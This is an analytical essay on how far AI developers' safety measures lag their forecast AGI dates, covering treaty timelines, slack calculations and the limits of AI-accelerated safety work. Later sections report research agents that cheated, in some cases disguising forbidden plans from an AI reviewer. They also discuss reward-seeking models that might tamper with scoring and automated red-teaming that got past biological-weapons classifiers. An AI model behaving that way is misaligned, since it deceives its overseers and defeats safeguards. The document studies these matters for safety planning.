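The most detailed schedule for a US–China agreement is in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo published in July 2026. In the scenario for their proposal, Plan A, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. The deal arrives "only in the nick of time", and without it companies would have fully automated AI research in 2030. The forecasters recommend this plan but don't expect governments to follow it.

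Under the agreement, the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which few factories can make. They would then trace existing chips and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. The authors think the governments could find 98.5 percent of the existing chips, and calculate that a country secretly using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

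An agreement in 2029 would come 30 to 41 months after the plan's publication, which is faster than the test ban or the INF Treaty but slower than New START. If formal talks began in January 2027 and went as fast as the two quick treaties, the agreement would be in force between October 2028 and February 2029. At the pace of the test ban and the INF Treaty, it would arrive between late 2031 and mid-2033. Plan A's date is possible but optimistic, and it requires negotiations to begin soon. It also allows more time than some developers say there is, since it falls at least nine months after OpenAI's March 2028 target for its automated researcher.

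Critics doubt that the United States and China would sign at all. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that verification can't settle who keeps the lead. Plan A attracts China by letting its companies catch up, the concession Washington would find hardest to accept. A forum post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that each country could cripple the other's computing but would have no procedure for settling disputes before resorting to this. Its author also doubts that China, perhaps eight months behind, would feel desperate enough to accept such invasive inspections. A co-author of the plan replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, but conceded that China would have much weaker reasons to sign if it caught up.

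If the critics are right about bargaining, better instruments won't shorten the talks much. The INF Treaty took six years to negotiate, including more than a year after the Soviet delegation walked out.

### Work that can overlap

Diplomats can start talks before verification research is finished. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures jointly. Article VII of the draft treaty accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would have the treaty's own agency continue the research after countries had signed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that early research and policy work makes later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk. The central estimates are 24 months for the verification tools and 42 for the treaty, so the two would take five and a half years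 in sequence or three and a half in parallel.

Domestic law can come before outside auditing and international agreements. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says that the US government could already make American companies slow down with little preparation. It describes a temporary pause on improving frontier models as the simplest measure. A legal limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors, would work better but take longer to prepare, because somebody has to find and train the assessors.

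Other steps can't start until earlier ones are finished. Compulsory audits need standards first, and inspectors can't enter a foreign data centre until its government agrees. Steps that can overlap also need the same small group of specialists, since the people who could inspect a data centre for a treaty are often the ones who could audit a developer for Illinois.

The estimates below are in months and start from a bill, a commitment or the opening of talks.

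| Work | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State law on frontier AI | 12 | 22 | 36 | California, New York and the upper limit for Illinois |
| EU law on frontier AI | 26 | 51 | 87 | AI Act: the rules for general-purpose models, counted from 2023 and from 2021, and the last high-risk duties |
| Embedded evaluator | 1 | 6 | Unknown | METR at Anthropic, and the allowance in Anthropic's proposed law |
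| Compulsory audits | 18 | 33 | 36 | Sarbanes–Oxley for the central value. Illinois for the others, with the low value assuming a very quick bill |
| Verification tools | 12 | 24 | Unknown | One published estimate |
| US–China treaty | 21 | 42 | 78 | The four treaties above, with their median as the central value |

An emergency could shorten any of the legal timelines to weeks, but it would shorten the time needed to prepare the auditors and the instruments much less. Developers can begin that preparation without waiting for a government. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote when he signed the July statement that he would like the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved.

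## Calculating the latest date to start

A developer with one date for the target event and one lead time for each safety measure can subtract each lead time from that date to find the latest start date for each measure. Real forecasts and lead times are uncertain, and allowing for that usually makes the deadlines earlier.

### With single dates

The basic formula is:

latest start date = target date − remaining lead time

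Suppose a developer expects the target event at the end of 2028 and still has to build three measures. A testing tool takes 6 months to build, a set of safeguards takes 24 and a secure data centre takes 48. The developer has to start the tool by the end of June 2028, the safeguards by the end of 2026 and the data centre by the end of 2024.

These dates assume that no measure has to wait for another. If the safeguards can't begin until the tool works, the developer should allow 30 months from the start of work on the tool instead of 6 months, which makes the tool's latest start date the end of June 2026.

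The written plan is due before any of this work begins:

plan due = earliest latest start date among the parts − time needed to agree on the plan

Three months is a reasonable allowance for reaching agreement. Anthropic gave itself 88 days for its policy framework on the pace of AI development, and a full safety plan involves more departments. With that allowance, the developer in the example needed its written plan by the end of September 2024, more than four years before the event.

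A company doesn't need a full plan before it starts on the longest job. It could approve the data centre first and work out the rest during construction. But it can't know that the data centre is the longest job until somebody has listed the parts of the plan and estimated their lead times. The formula gives the deadline for that list, and the details of the shorter jobs can come later.

Slack is the number of months until the target date minus the remaining lead time. On 31 December 2026, the tool has 18 months of slack, the safeguards have none and the data centre has minus 24. FDOT gets the same result by subtracting a job's earliest possible finish date from its latest allowable one. That method is easier when a company has published a completion date but no lead time.

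### When the dates are uncertain

A measure is late if the event arrives before the work ends. The chance of being late depends on the whole range of possible arrival dates and durations of the work.

Suppose a developer sees a 20 percent chance of the event by the end of 2027 and a 50 percent chance by the end of 2028. It starts work on a safeguard on 1 January 2027, and the work is equally likely to take 12 or 24 months.

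The project takes 18 months on average, so it should finish at the end of June 2028. The median arrival date for AGI is the end of 2028, which leaves six months of slack.

The chance of being late is nevertheless 35 percent. If the work takes 12 months, it ends at the end of 2027, and there is a 20 percent chance that the event has already happened. If it takes 24 months, that chance is 50 percent. Each duration has a probability of one half, so the calculation is:

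0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 50% = 35%

Kelley and Walker had trouble calculating backward with uncertain durations. A planner can avoid this by picking a start date, calculating the chance of being late, and trying earlier dates until that chance is acceptable. The table shows the results for three start dates. These figures are based on the assumptions that the event doesn't happen before 2027, that its probability rises evenly within each year, and that it rises as fast in 2029 as in 2028.

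| Work starts | Slack with central values | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | 18 months | 10% |
| 1 January 2027 | 6 months | 35% |
| 1 July 2027 | None | 50% |

A project that starts on the latest date calculated from central values is therefore as likely as not to be late. Keeping the chance of being late to no more than 10 percent requires starting a year and a half earlier. By 1 January 2027, starting immediately would not be enough to get the chance down to 10 percent, because it would be 20 percent even if the work were certain to take only 12 months.

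The 35 percent also assumes that the duration of the safety work is independent of the arrival date, but the two could easily be connected. If the event comes early because the company moved its best people and most of its chips to building more capable models, the safety work will probably also run slowly. In the extreme case, where the work takes 24 months whenever the event comes by the end of 2028, the chance of being late rises to 50 percent. If instead the tools that bring the event forward also speed up the safety work, the chance could fall to 20 percent, though whether AI can shorten the work that much is a separate question. Without knowing how the two are connected, the developer can say only that the chance lies between 20 and 50 percent.

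### Three tasks at once

Suppose a safety plan requires three teams, working in parallel, to each finish a task by the same fixed deadline, and each team has an independent 80 percent chance of doing so. The chance that all three finish on time is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. Each team leader can correctly report that their task will probably be done on time, even though the plan as a whole has only about an even chance. With ten such tasks, the chance falls to about 11 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of finishing all three tasks on time, each team would need about a 97 percent chance.

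Multiplying the probabilities is right for a fixed deadline, but it exaggerates the problem when the deadline is uncertain, because a later AGI date helps all the teams at once. In the illustrative case, a single safeguard started in January 2027 has a 65 percent chance of being on time. Multiplying gives a 27 percent chance that three such safeguards are all on time, but the correct figure is 54 percent. There is a 50 percent chance that AGI arrives after the end of 2028, when all three will be ready however long they take. The other 4 percentage points or so come from cases where AGI arrives during 2028 and all three take only 12 months.

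Adding two more tasks therefore raises the chance of being late from 35 to 46 percent. The average time to finish all the work also rises, from 18 months to 22.5, which leaves 1.5 months of slack with central values. A plan with many parts needs more time than its longest part seems to need, even when no part has to wait for another.

### The planning fallacy

The durations so far have been guesses, and people tend to guess too low. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. People predict how long a project will take by imagining the steps, and they pay too little attention to how long similar projects took. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and they took just over 55.

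Reference-class forecasting is the usual remedy for estimates that are too low. The planner measures how far similar finished projects overran and raises the new estimate by the same proportion. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed the method from Kahneman and Tversky's work. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5 percent of the projects in his database of more than 16,000 met both their budget and their schedule.

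His schedule figures for particular kinds of project are more useful here. In *Should we build more large dams?* (2014), Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues examined 245 dams. Eight in ten finished late, and construction took 44 percent longer than planned on average. In 2011, Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier looked at 1,471 information technology projects. The average cost overrun was 27 percent, but one project in six had an average cost overrun of 200 percent and a schedule overrun of almost 70 percent.

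A safety measure planned to take 24 months would take about 35 if it overran like the average dam, and about 41 if it overran like the worst sixth of the IT projects.

There is no reference class of finished projects to secure or align AI as capable as top researchers. Dams are a fair comparison for a hardened data centre, which also involves a building site and unusual equipment, but a poor one for a classifier that a small team can rewrite in a week. Anthropic's Roadmap is a closer comparison, and most of its finished goals were roughly on time, but those were mainly documents and prototypes. Flyvbjerg's overrun figures are also disputed. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued in 2018 that they exaggerate overruns by measuring from early estimates, made before a project's scope is settled.

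A planner should add the 44 percent average overrun only to forecasts. The 20 months that Anthropic took over its ASL-3 safeguards already includes any delays, so adding 44 percent would count them twice. The SL5 Task Force's three years is a planned duration, so an average overrun would add about 16 months.

The size of the adjustment also depends on how much risk the planner will accept. When the British transport department adopted the method in 2004, it told planners of rail projects to add 40 percent to the estimated cost if they would accept an even chance of going over budget, and 68 percent if they would accept no more than a 10 percent chance.

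### How much lateness to accept

Starting earlier reduces a developer's chance of being late, but it takes staff away from other work. If they build a safeguard two years before anyone needs it, they may also have to rebuild it for a model whose design they didn't foresee. A developer should therefore accept some chance of being late.

Suppose each month that the safeguard sits finished and unused costs $10 million, and each month that the event has happened without it costs $90 million. Call the chance of being late *p*. Starting a month earlier saves $90 million with probability *p* and wastes $10 million with probability 1 − *p*. The developer should keep choosing earlier start dates until the two balance:

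90 × *p* = 10 × (1 − *p*)

The answer is 10 percent. In general:

tolerable chance of being late = cost of being early ÷ (cost of being early + cost of being late)

Operations researchers use the same rule in the newsvendor problem, where a seller has to decide how many newspapers to buy before knowing how many customers will come. If being late is 99 times as bad as being early, the tolerable chance of being late is 1 percent. If they are equally bad, it is 50 percent, and this is the only case in which it is right to plan with median dates.

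The answer depends heavily on whose costs go into the formula. In the same example, a company that would bear only a tenth of the cost of being late, with the public bearing the rest, would tolerate a 53 percent chance of being late. It could do the calculation correctly and still start far too late for everyone else. Regulators therefore have good reason to set the tolerable chance themselves.

The formula also assumes that the harm grows month by month. That suits a leak or a run of cyberattacks, but for a catastrophe that happens once, the developer should compare the cost of starting a month earlier with the resulting reduction in risk. In the illustrative case, starting in January 2026 instead of January 2027 reduces the chance of being late by 25 percentage points, or about 2 points a month. If being late meant losing $100 billion, which is less than the damage Amodei fears from a swarm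 of agents, each month of earlier work would be worth about $2 billion, far more than the staff would cost.

When the duration of the work is fairly certain, a developer that tolerates a 10 percent chance of being late should count back from the date by which it sees a 10 percent chance of AGI. It should count back from the median date only if it accepts a 50 percent chance of being late.

### Slack in December 2026

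The dates in the table below refer to somewhat different events. OpenAI's target is a system that, according to Fortune (2026), could set its own research questions, while Anthropic's earliest date requires only a dramatic acceleration of research. For Google DeepMind, the table uses both ends of Hassabis's latest range. It also uses the end of 2030, which is the most generous reading of the laboratory's 2025 safety paper. According to Fortune (2025), the paper describes the timing as "highly uncertain."

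The table shows the slack in months on 31 December 2026 for measures with 6, 24 and 48 months of work remaining. Six months is typical of a prototype, and 24 is in the range for strong safeguards or tools to verify a treaty. Forty-eight months is closer to the estimates for the highest level of security and for OpenAI's abandoned project to align superintelligence.

| Developer and date | Kind of date | Months away | 6 months of work | 24 months of work | 48 months of work |
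|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 31 March 2027 | Earliest | 3 | −3 | −21 | −45 |
| OpenAI, 31 March 2028 | Target | 15 | 9 | −9 | −33 |
| Anthropic, 30 June 2028 | Roughly median | 18 | 12 | −6 | −30 |
| Google DeepMind, 31 October 2028 | Early end of range | 22 | 16 | −2 | −26 |
| Google DeepMind, 31 October 2029 | Late end of range | 34 | 28 | 10 | −14 |
| Google DeepMind, 31 December 2030 | Plausible by then | 48 | 42 | 24 | 0 |

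A plan's overall slack is the slack of its tightest part, minus three months for reaching agreement. If OpenAI needs one measure that still requires 48 months of work, its plan is three years behind, even if everything else is easy.

The probability that the event will have happened by the stated date differs between developers, so the same slack carries different risks. If a measure's duration is fixed and its slack is negative, the chance that it will be late is at least the probability of the event by that date. For Anthropic's date of mid-2028, that probability is about half. A measure with 24 months of work left at the end of 2026 would finish at the end of 2028, so by Anthropic's forecast it is more likely to be late than not.

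Short measures also look worse when probability is taken into account. Six months of work would end on 30 June 2027, leaving Anthropic a year of slack before mid-2028. But a fair reading of the Roadmap gives a 10 to 50 percent chance that the event will have happened three months before the work ends. The chance of being late is at least as high, so it meets or exceeds the 10 percent limit throughout that range. On the lower reading of 5 to 30 percent, Anthropic might just stay within the limit.

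The latest date to start a safety measure can fall before the developer announces the target date it is calculated from. When OpenAI announced its March 2028 target in October 2025, a measure that takes 24 months still had about five months of slack, but one that takes 48 months would have had to start in March 2024, 19 months earlier. OpenAI didn't miss a deadline in March 2024, because it didn't have the target yet. But by announcing the target, it took on a schedule that the 48-month measure couldn't meet unless the work was shortened or the event delayed.

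### Work already under way

The calculation should use the remaining lead time. The total lead time includes work the team has already done, so using it makes a project look further behind schedule than it is.

Anthropic's company-wide security upgrade, for example, has a total lead time of about 16 months, from February 2026 to the target date of 1 July 2027. At the end of 2026, the company will be 10 months into the work, so 6 months will remain if the work is on schedule. Subtracting those 6 months from the 3 left before 31 March 2027 gives a slack of minus 3 months. Subtracting the full 16 months would give minus 13, because it would count the 10 months of work already done.

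The July 2027 target and the company's forecast of "early 2027" are on the same page of Anthropic's website, so finding this gap between them takes no outside estimate of lead times. To finish the upgrade by 31 March, the company would have to do the last six months of work in three months.

Anthropic could explain the gap in several ways. The upgrade is a long list of improvements, and those already finished will give some protection in March. Anthropic may also think the event is unlikely by then, or it could hold the model back for three months. But the public Roadmap doesn't give any of these as the reason for the gap. If the remaining work overruns like the average dam project, it will finish in mid-September.

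The monitoring of Anthropic's internal AI development is in a better position, because its target date of 1 January 2027 leaves three months of slack. But the company's study of extreme security finished four and a half months late, and a delay that long would more than use up the slack.

That study also shows the risk of calculating the remaining time by simply subtracting the months that have passed. With ten days left on the schedule, the work still needed another 148 days. A team that has used three quarters of its time has not necessarily done three quarters of the work, so the planner has to make a new estimate of the unfinished work.

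The error can go the other way when a team is growing. In a November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports that the documented time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent from January to September. A project there could have got more done in its last few months than in an equally long period before them. But new staff need training, and a larger team can't shorten some steps, such as getting a building permit.

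For SL5, the highest level of security, total and remaining lead time differ widely. The central estimate is 40 months from May 2025, and about 20 of those months will have passed by the end of 2026. If all 40 months of work still remained at that point, SL5 would be 25 months late for OpenAI's target, compared with five months late if the work had stayed on schedule since May 2025. The five-month figure is probably too low, because the draft standard's dates of 2028 or 2029 leave 12 to 36 months before a company could start adopting SL5.

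### Changing the inputs

Slack grows by one month for each month that a developer's AGI date moves later or the work gets shorter. Readers can therefore use the table to work out, in most cases, how wrong its inputs would have to be to change the conclusion.

The most robust result is for measures that need another 48 months of work. They would be late for every date in the table except the one from the most generous reading of the 2025 paper, which they would meet with no time to spare. They would still miss the other dates if each were a year later, or if the work took 36 months instead of 48. Meeting even the late end of Hassabis's range would require both changes. Meeting OpenAI's target would require cutting the work from 48 months to 15.

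Measures that need six more months of work are on time for every date except Anthropic's earliest, even if the work takes twice as long. A developer that is short of staff can postpone some of them if it is planning for a median or target date and has checked that no measure that takes longer depends on them.

Small changes in the forecasts can determine whether the 24-month measures are on time. They are two months late for the early end of Hassabis's range and ten months early for the late end. They are nine months late for OpenAI's target, but would be on time if it slipped to the end of 2028. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that earlier in 2026 Hassabis still thought AGI was three to five years away. The late end of his range has since moved at least 15 months closer, and that change alone took the same amount of slack from a 24-month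 measure.

Some measures that look late could still be on time, because the planning fallacy may also apply to building an automated researcher. In an April 2026 interview, Hassabis listed continuous learning, memory and reasoning among the unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide. But the safety work would probably overrun as well, and if both overrun by the same proportion, a late measure becomes later. With a 44 percent overrun on each side, OpenAI's 15 months become about 22 and the 24 months of safety work become about 35, so the slack falls from minus 9 months to minus 13. For that measure to be on time, the capability work would have to take 60 percent longer than planned while the safety work ran to schedule, and OpenAI says its previous target didn't slip.

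A developer has more room to dispute the list of measures. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described the aim as an automated researcher that works under human supervision. The company separately admitted that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement. It could therefore argue that the longest job, the alignment of superintelligence, doesn't have to be finished by March 2028, because people will still be supervising the research. If that is right, the alignment work isn't 33 months late, but any other 48-month measure that the supervised researcher needs still is. OpenAI would also have to say what event the alignment work must precede and when it expects that event.

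## Whether AI systems can shorten safety work in time

The lead times so far mostly come from work that people did, or from plans that assumed people would do the work. A developer can object that these figures are already out of date. If AI soon does most of the research, a safeguard that took 20 months in 2025 might take a fraction of that in 2027, and a plan that looks a year late could finish early. This is the developer's best reply to the charge of being overdue, because a company that forecasts AI matching its top researchers should also expect it to match its top safety researchers.

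OpenAI has relied on this idea since at least 2023, when its four-year plan for alignment assumed an automated alignment researcher. It now says it is "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment" by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that models now help build their successors, and asks whether they can "provide the same kind of uplift for alignment researchers".

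However, Anthropic is also considering asking governments to limit the pace of AI development because automated research "could accelerate progress faster than governance or safety measures can keep up". AI could make safety work much faster than it is today and still leave it further behind if AI development speeds up even more.

### Ten faults and 28 researchers

The most detailed evidence for the objection comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The study tested whether AI agents could fix ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

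Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel, after four other agents had surveyed the research literature for them. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and submitted the code to an AI monitor for approval. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and received a score. The agents shared their results and tried again for up to 48 hours.

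The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method had closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 40 to 70 out of 100 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the model on every benchmark. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

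The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their top methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults, and submitted 30 in total. On all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent. The agents cost about $4 an hour each to run, and the humans were paid $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their performance.

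Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. The humans submitted an idea and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which overstates their performance because some attempts were lucky. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the checks for damage and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

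The fixes for all ten faults also reduced the ability to follow instructions. For five of the faults, the drop was 9.5 to 12 points, just small enough to pass the check for damage, which could only catch drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

### Red-teaming in two days

Anthropic's other result is closer to the work in a real safety plan. Between 20 April and 11 September 2026, the company paid outsiders to find ways past three generations of its biological weapons classifiers on eight questions. It then gave its automated red-teaming system the same task. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders had taken weeks to months.

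Finding a vulnerability in two days instead of a month is a fifteenfold speed-up, but someone still has to fix it and check that the fix hasn't created another. Attackers could also build similar systems, so the classifiers may have to meet a higher standard.

Anthropic ran both tests on its own models and judged the red-teaming result itself. It has published only a paragraph on the red-teaming, though it has promised a longer account. Both tasks were well specified, and a computer could score each attempt quickly. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, and they see the human's job as choosing or building the benchmarks. The agents have mainly shown that they can do the next step quickly once somebody has built good benchmarks, and a delay in building those would delay the whole safety plan.

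### Speeding up part of a job

AI can only shorten the part of a job that it can do:

new duration = part that cannot be sped up + (remaining part ÷ speed-up)

Suppose a safety measure needs 24 months, of which 10 are fixed because they go to things like construction or outside review. If AI makes the other 14 months of work go four times as fast, the measure takes 10 + 14 ÷ 4, or 13.5 months, so the whole job goes less than twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up of the same work would cut the total to 11.4 months, and no speed-up could cut it below 10. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

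The next table shows the speed-up a measure would need to finish by each developer's date. It assumes that work starts at the end of 2026, that AI help is available from the first day and that the dates don't change. The 48-month measure has the same proportion of fixed work as the 24-month one.

| Developer and date | Months away | 24 months of work, 10 fixed | 48 months of work, 20 fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
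| Anthropic, 31 March 2027 | 3 | Impossible | Impossible |
| OpenAI, 31 March 2028 | 15 | 2.8 times | Impossible |
| Anthropic, 30 June 2028 | 18 | 1.8 times | Impossible |
| Google DeepMind, 31 October 2028 | 22 | 1.2 times | 14 times |
| Google DeepMind, 31 October 2029 | 34 | None needed | 2 times |

The objection is strong for the 24-month measure. A fourfold speed-up would change OpenAI's slack from minus 9 months to plus 1.5, and a threefold one would be just enough. For the 48-month measure, the objection fails against the three nearest dates however good the AI is, because the fixed part alone takes longer than the time available. A developer that claims it can still finish such a measure in time has to show that the fixed part takes less than 20 months, and better benchmark scores won't help show that.

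### The target date moves too

The table is based on developers' stated AGI dates staying fixed, which is a favorable assumption for them. AI that speeds up safety research will probably speed up other AI research too, which would move those dates earlier.

Suppose that without any speedup from AI, capability work would reach the target event in 16 months, and the safety measure would take 24 months, 10 of which AI can't shorten. The measure would be 8 months late. If AI sped up only the safety work, cutting it to 13.5 months, the measure would be ready 2.5 months early. But if AI also doubled the pace of capability work, the event would arrive in 8 months and the measure would be 5.5 months late. Even infinitely fast safety research wouldn't be enough, because the 10 fixed months are longer than the 8 available.

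METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The 16 months would become about 12 at the lower speed and about 5 at the higher one, and the measure would be late in both cases.

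METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, drawing on scores for unreleased models and about 15 interviews. The firmest number comes from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the reason for this acceleration. It guesses that the use of AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considers that number very uncertain.

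The estimate could be too high, because the index favours tasks that are easy to grade and because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low, since some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months. Outsiders can do little to settle this because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat.

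In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, but the gap between that figure and the company's twofold speedup is roughly what Amdahl's law predicts. If people really did their own tasks 12 times as fast while the company went only twice as fast, about 45 percent of the old working time must have gone to work that AI didn't speed up. Safety research inside the same company would run into many of the same delays.

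Whether to halve the time left before a developer's stated date depends on the pace of progress the developer assumed when giving it. Anthropic's recent statements come from people who could see the acceleration, so halving their timelines would count it twice. If OpenAI assumed the old pace when it set its March 2028 target, and has since sped up as much as Anthropic, the 15 months left at the end of 2026 would shrink to 7.5, and its automated researcher would arrive in August 2027. But OpenAI still states March 2028, and METR's figure is only for Anthropic, so it is fairer to keep that date.

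Anthropic's target event may already have happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seems to have been crossed. thezvi includes her comment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and adds that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If Cotra is right, it is too late for AI labour to help put missing safety measures in place before the event.

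### What AI can and can't compress

The parts of a safety plan differ greatly in how much of their work is fixed. The table applies a fourfold speed-up to the central lead times for work started from scratch. The fixed amounts are rough guesses, and readers can substitute their own.

| Work | Months without the speed-up | Fixed part | Months with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype or research tool | 6 | 1 | 2.3 |
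| Safeguards like ASL-3 | 20 | 8 | 11 |
| Tools to verify a treaty | 24 | 12 | 15 |
| SL5 security | 40 | 28 | 31 |
| Compulsory audits | 33 | 29 | 30 |
| State law on frontier AI | 22 | 20 | 20.5 |
| US–China treaty | 42 | 40 | 40.5 |

AI systems shorten coding and experiments the most, but some experiments still have to run for a long time. The agents in the August study could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour. Chen and colleagues point out that more serious faults may only show up when a model works on its own for days, and that researchers might need many such runs to see them reliably. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

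AI shortens construction much less. It can help design a secure data centre and look for flaws in its software, but builders still have to pour the concrete and suppliers have to deliver the hardware.

AI can draft a bill in minutes, but most of the time needed to pass a law goes to other steps. Lawmakers can complete those steps much faster in an emergency, but faster research does not shorten them.

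Building trust in the results may be the hardest part to shorten. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic and wrote a report of about 100 pages, yet its view of what might hold back further progress changed several times as more information came in. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in more than one way, and METR's staff still disagreed at the end. An AI assistant could have summarised the data in an hour, but it would have been less useful for settling the disagreement, particularly since the question was how far people can rely on AI.

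People discover some of a model's faults only when they use it. In a post about cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, but says that finding a model's most worrying behaviour before release is still difficult.

### Trusting the help

The AI that could help most with safety is also the one the safety plan is meant to deal with. It arrives at or near the deadline, and someone has to show that it is trustworthy before relying on its work.

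A safety plan that relies on AI can fail just because the better AI arrives too late. Suppose a safety measure is due in 15 months and needs 14 months of research at today's pace, plus 10 months of work that AI can't speed up. Suppose also that AI makes research 1.5 times as fast for the first ten months and four times as fast after that. If the 10 months are for construction that can be done first, the research starts in month ten with the better AI and takes 3.5 months, so the measure is ready 1.5 months early. If they are for an outside review of the research, they have to come last. The research then takes about 9.3 months with the weaker AI, and the measure is more than four months late. A developer counting on AI should therefore start construction now and expect AI to help least with research that needs outside review at the end.

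The agents in the August study were not always trustworthy. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Usually an agent reran the same method to try for a luckier score, but in eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. One reasoned that "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. None of the methods the researchers reported as results came from cheating.

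That record is fairly reassuring, but it covers only the cheating that Chen and colleagues caught. The monitor that approved the code and the one that confirmed the cheating both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so a blind spot in the model could affect all of them. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents weren't strongly trying to avoid detection, and that a model that pursued reward more strongly might tamper with the scoring. Using more agents may make this worse. In another study, summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

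One way out of the circle is to have a weaker model that people already trust align its stronger successor, then repeat the process. In an early attempt, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 align a slightly more capable model, an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best one raised the unfinished model's alignment score to 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scores 72 percent.

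This is impressive for two and a half days of work, and it is probably the best evidence developers have for their plan. But the two models were very close in ability, at 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The method also depends on an automated audit to measure how well aligned the stronger model is. If the audit misses a fault, each generation can pass it on to the next and still score well.

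People, with help from today's models, therefore have to do some of the safety work before the handover. They need tests that a model can't distinguish from real use, monitors that don't share the researcher's blind spots, and security for the systems that the agents run on. Later AI can't shorten this work, however fast it is, because the work has to be finished first.

Developers control how much AI labour goes to safety. Agents that cost $4 an hour don't need to be recruited, and a company could move thousands of them from capability work to safety work in a day if it gave them the computing power. OpenAI's 2023 alignment team struggled to get computing power, according to one of its leaders. A company that expects AI to speed up safety work enough to meet its schedule could publish the share of its computing power reserved for safety, the problems it will assign to AI agents, and the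 test an agent must pass before anyone relies on its results.

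## Gaining time by slowing down, and plans triggered by capabilities

A developer that can't finish its safety work sooner can try to delay the target event. It decides which models to train, when to start and what to use them for, so its forecast partly reflects its own plans. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some of their own work and asked for rules that would bind everyone.

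A developer can also argue that it doesn't need a date. Its plan could list what has to be in place before a model reaches a certain capability, whenever that happens.

### The delays of 2026

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model in November 2026. It moved the start to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

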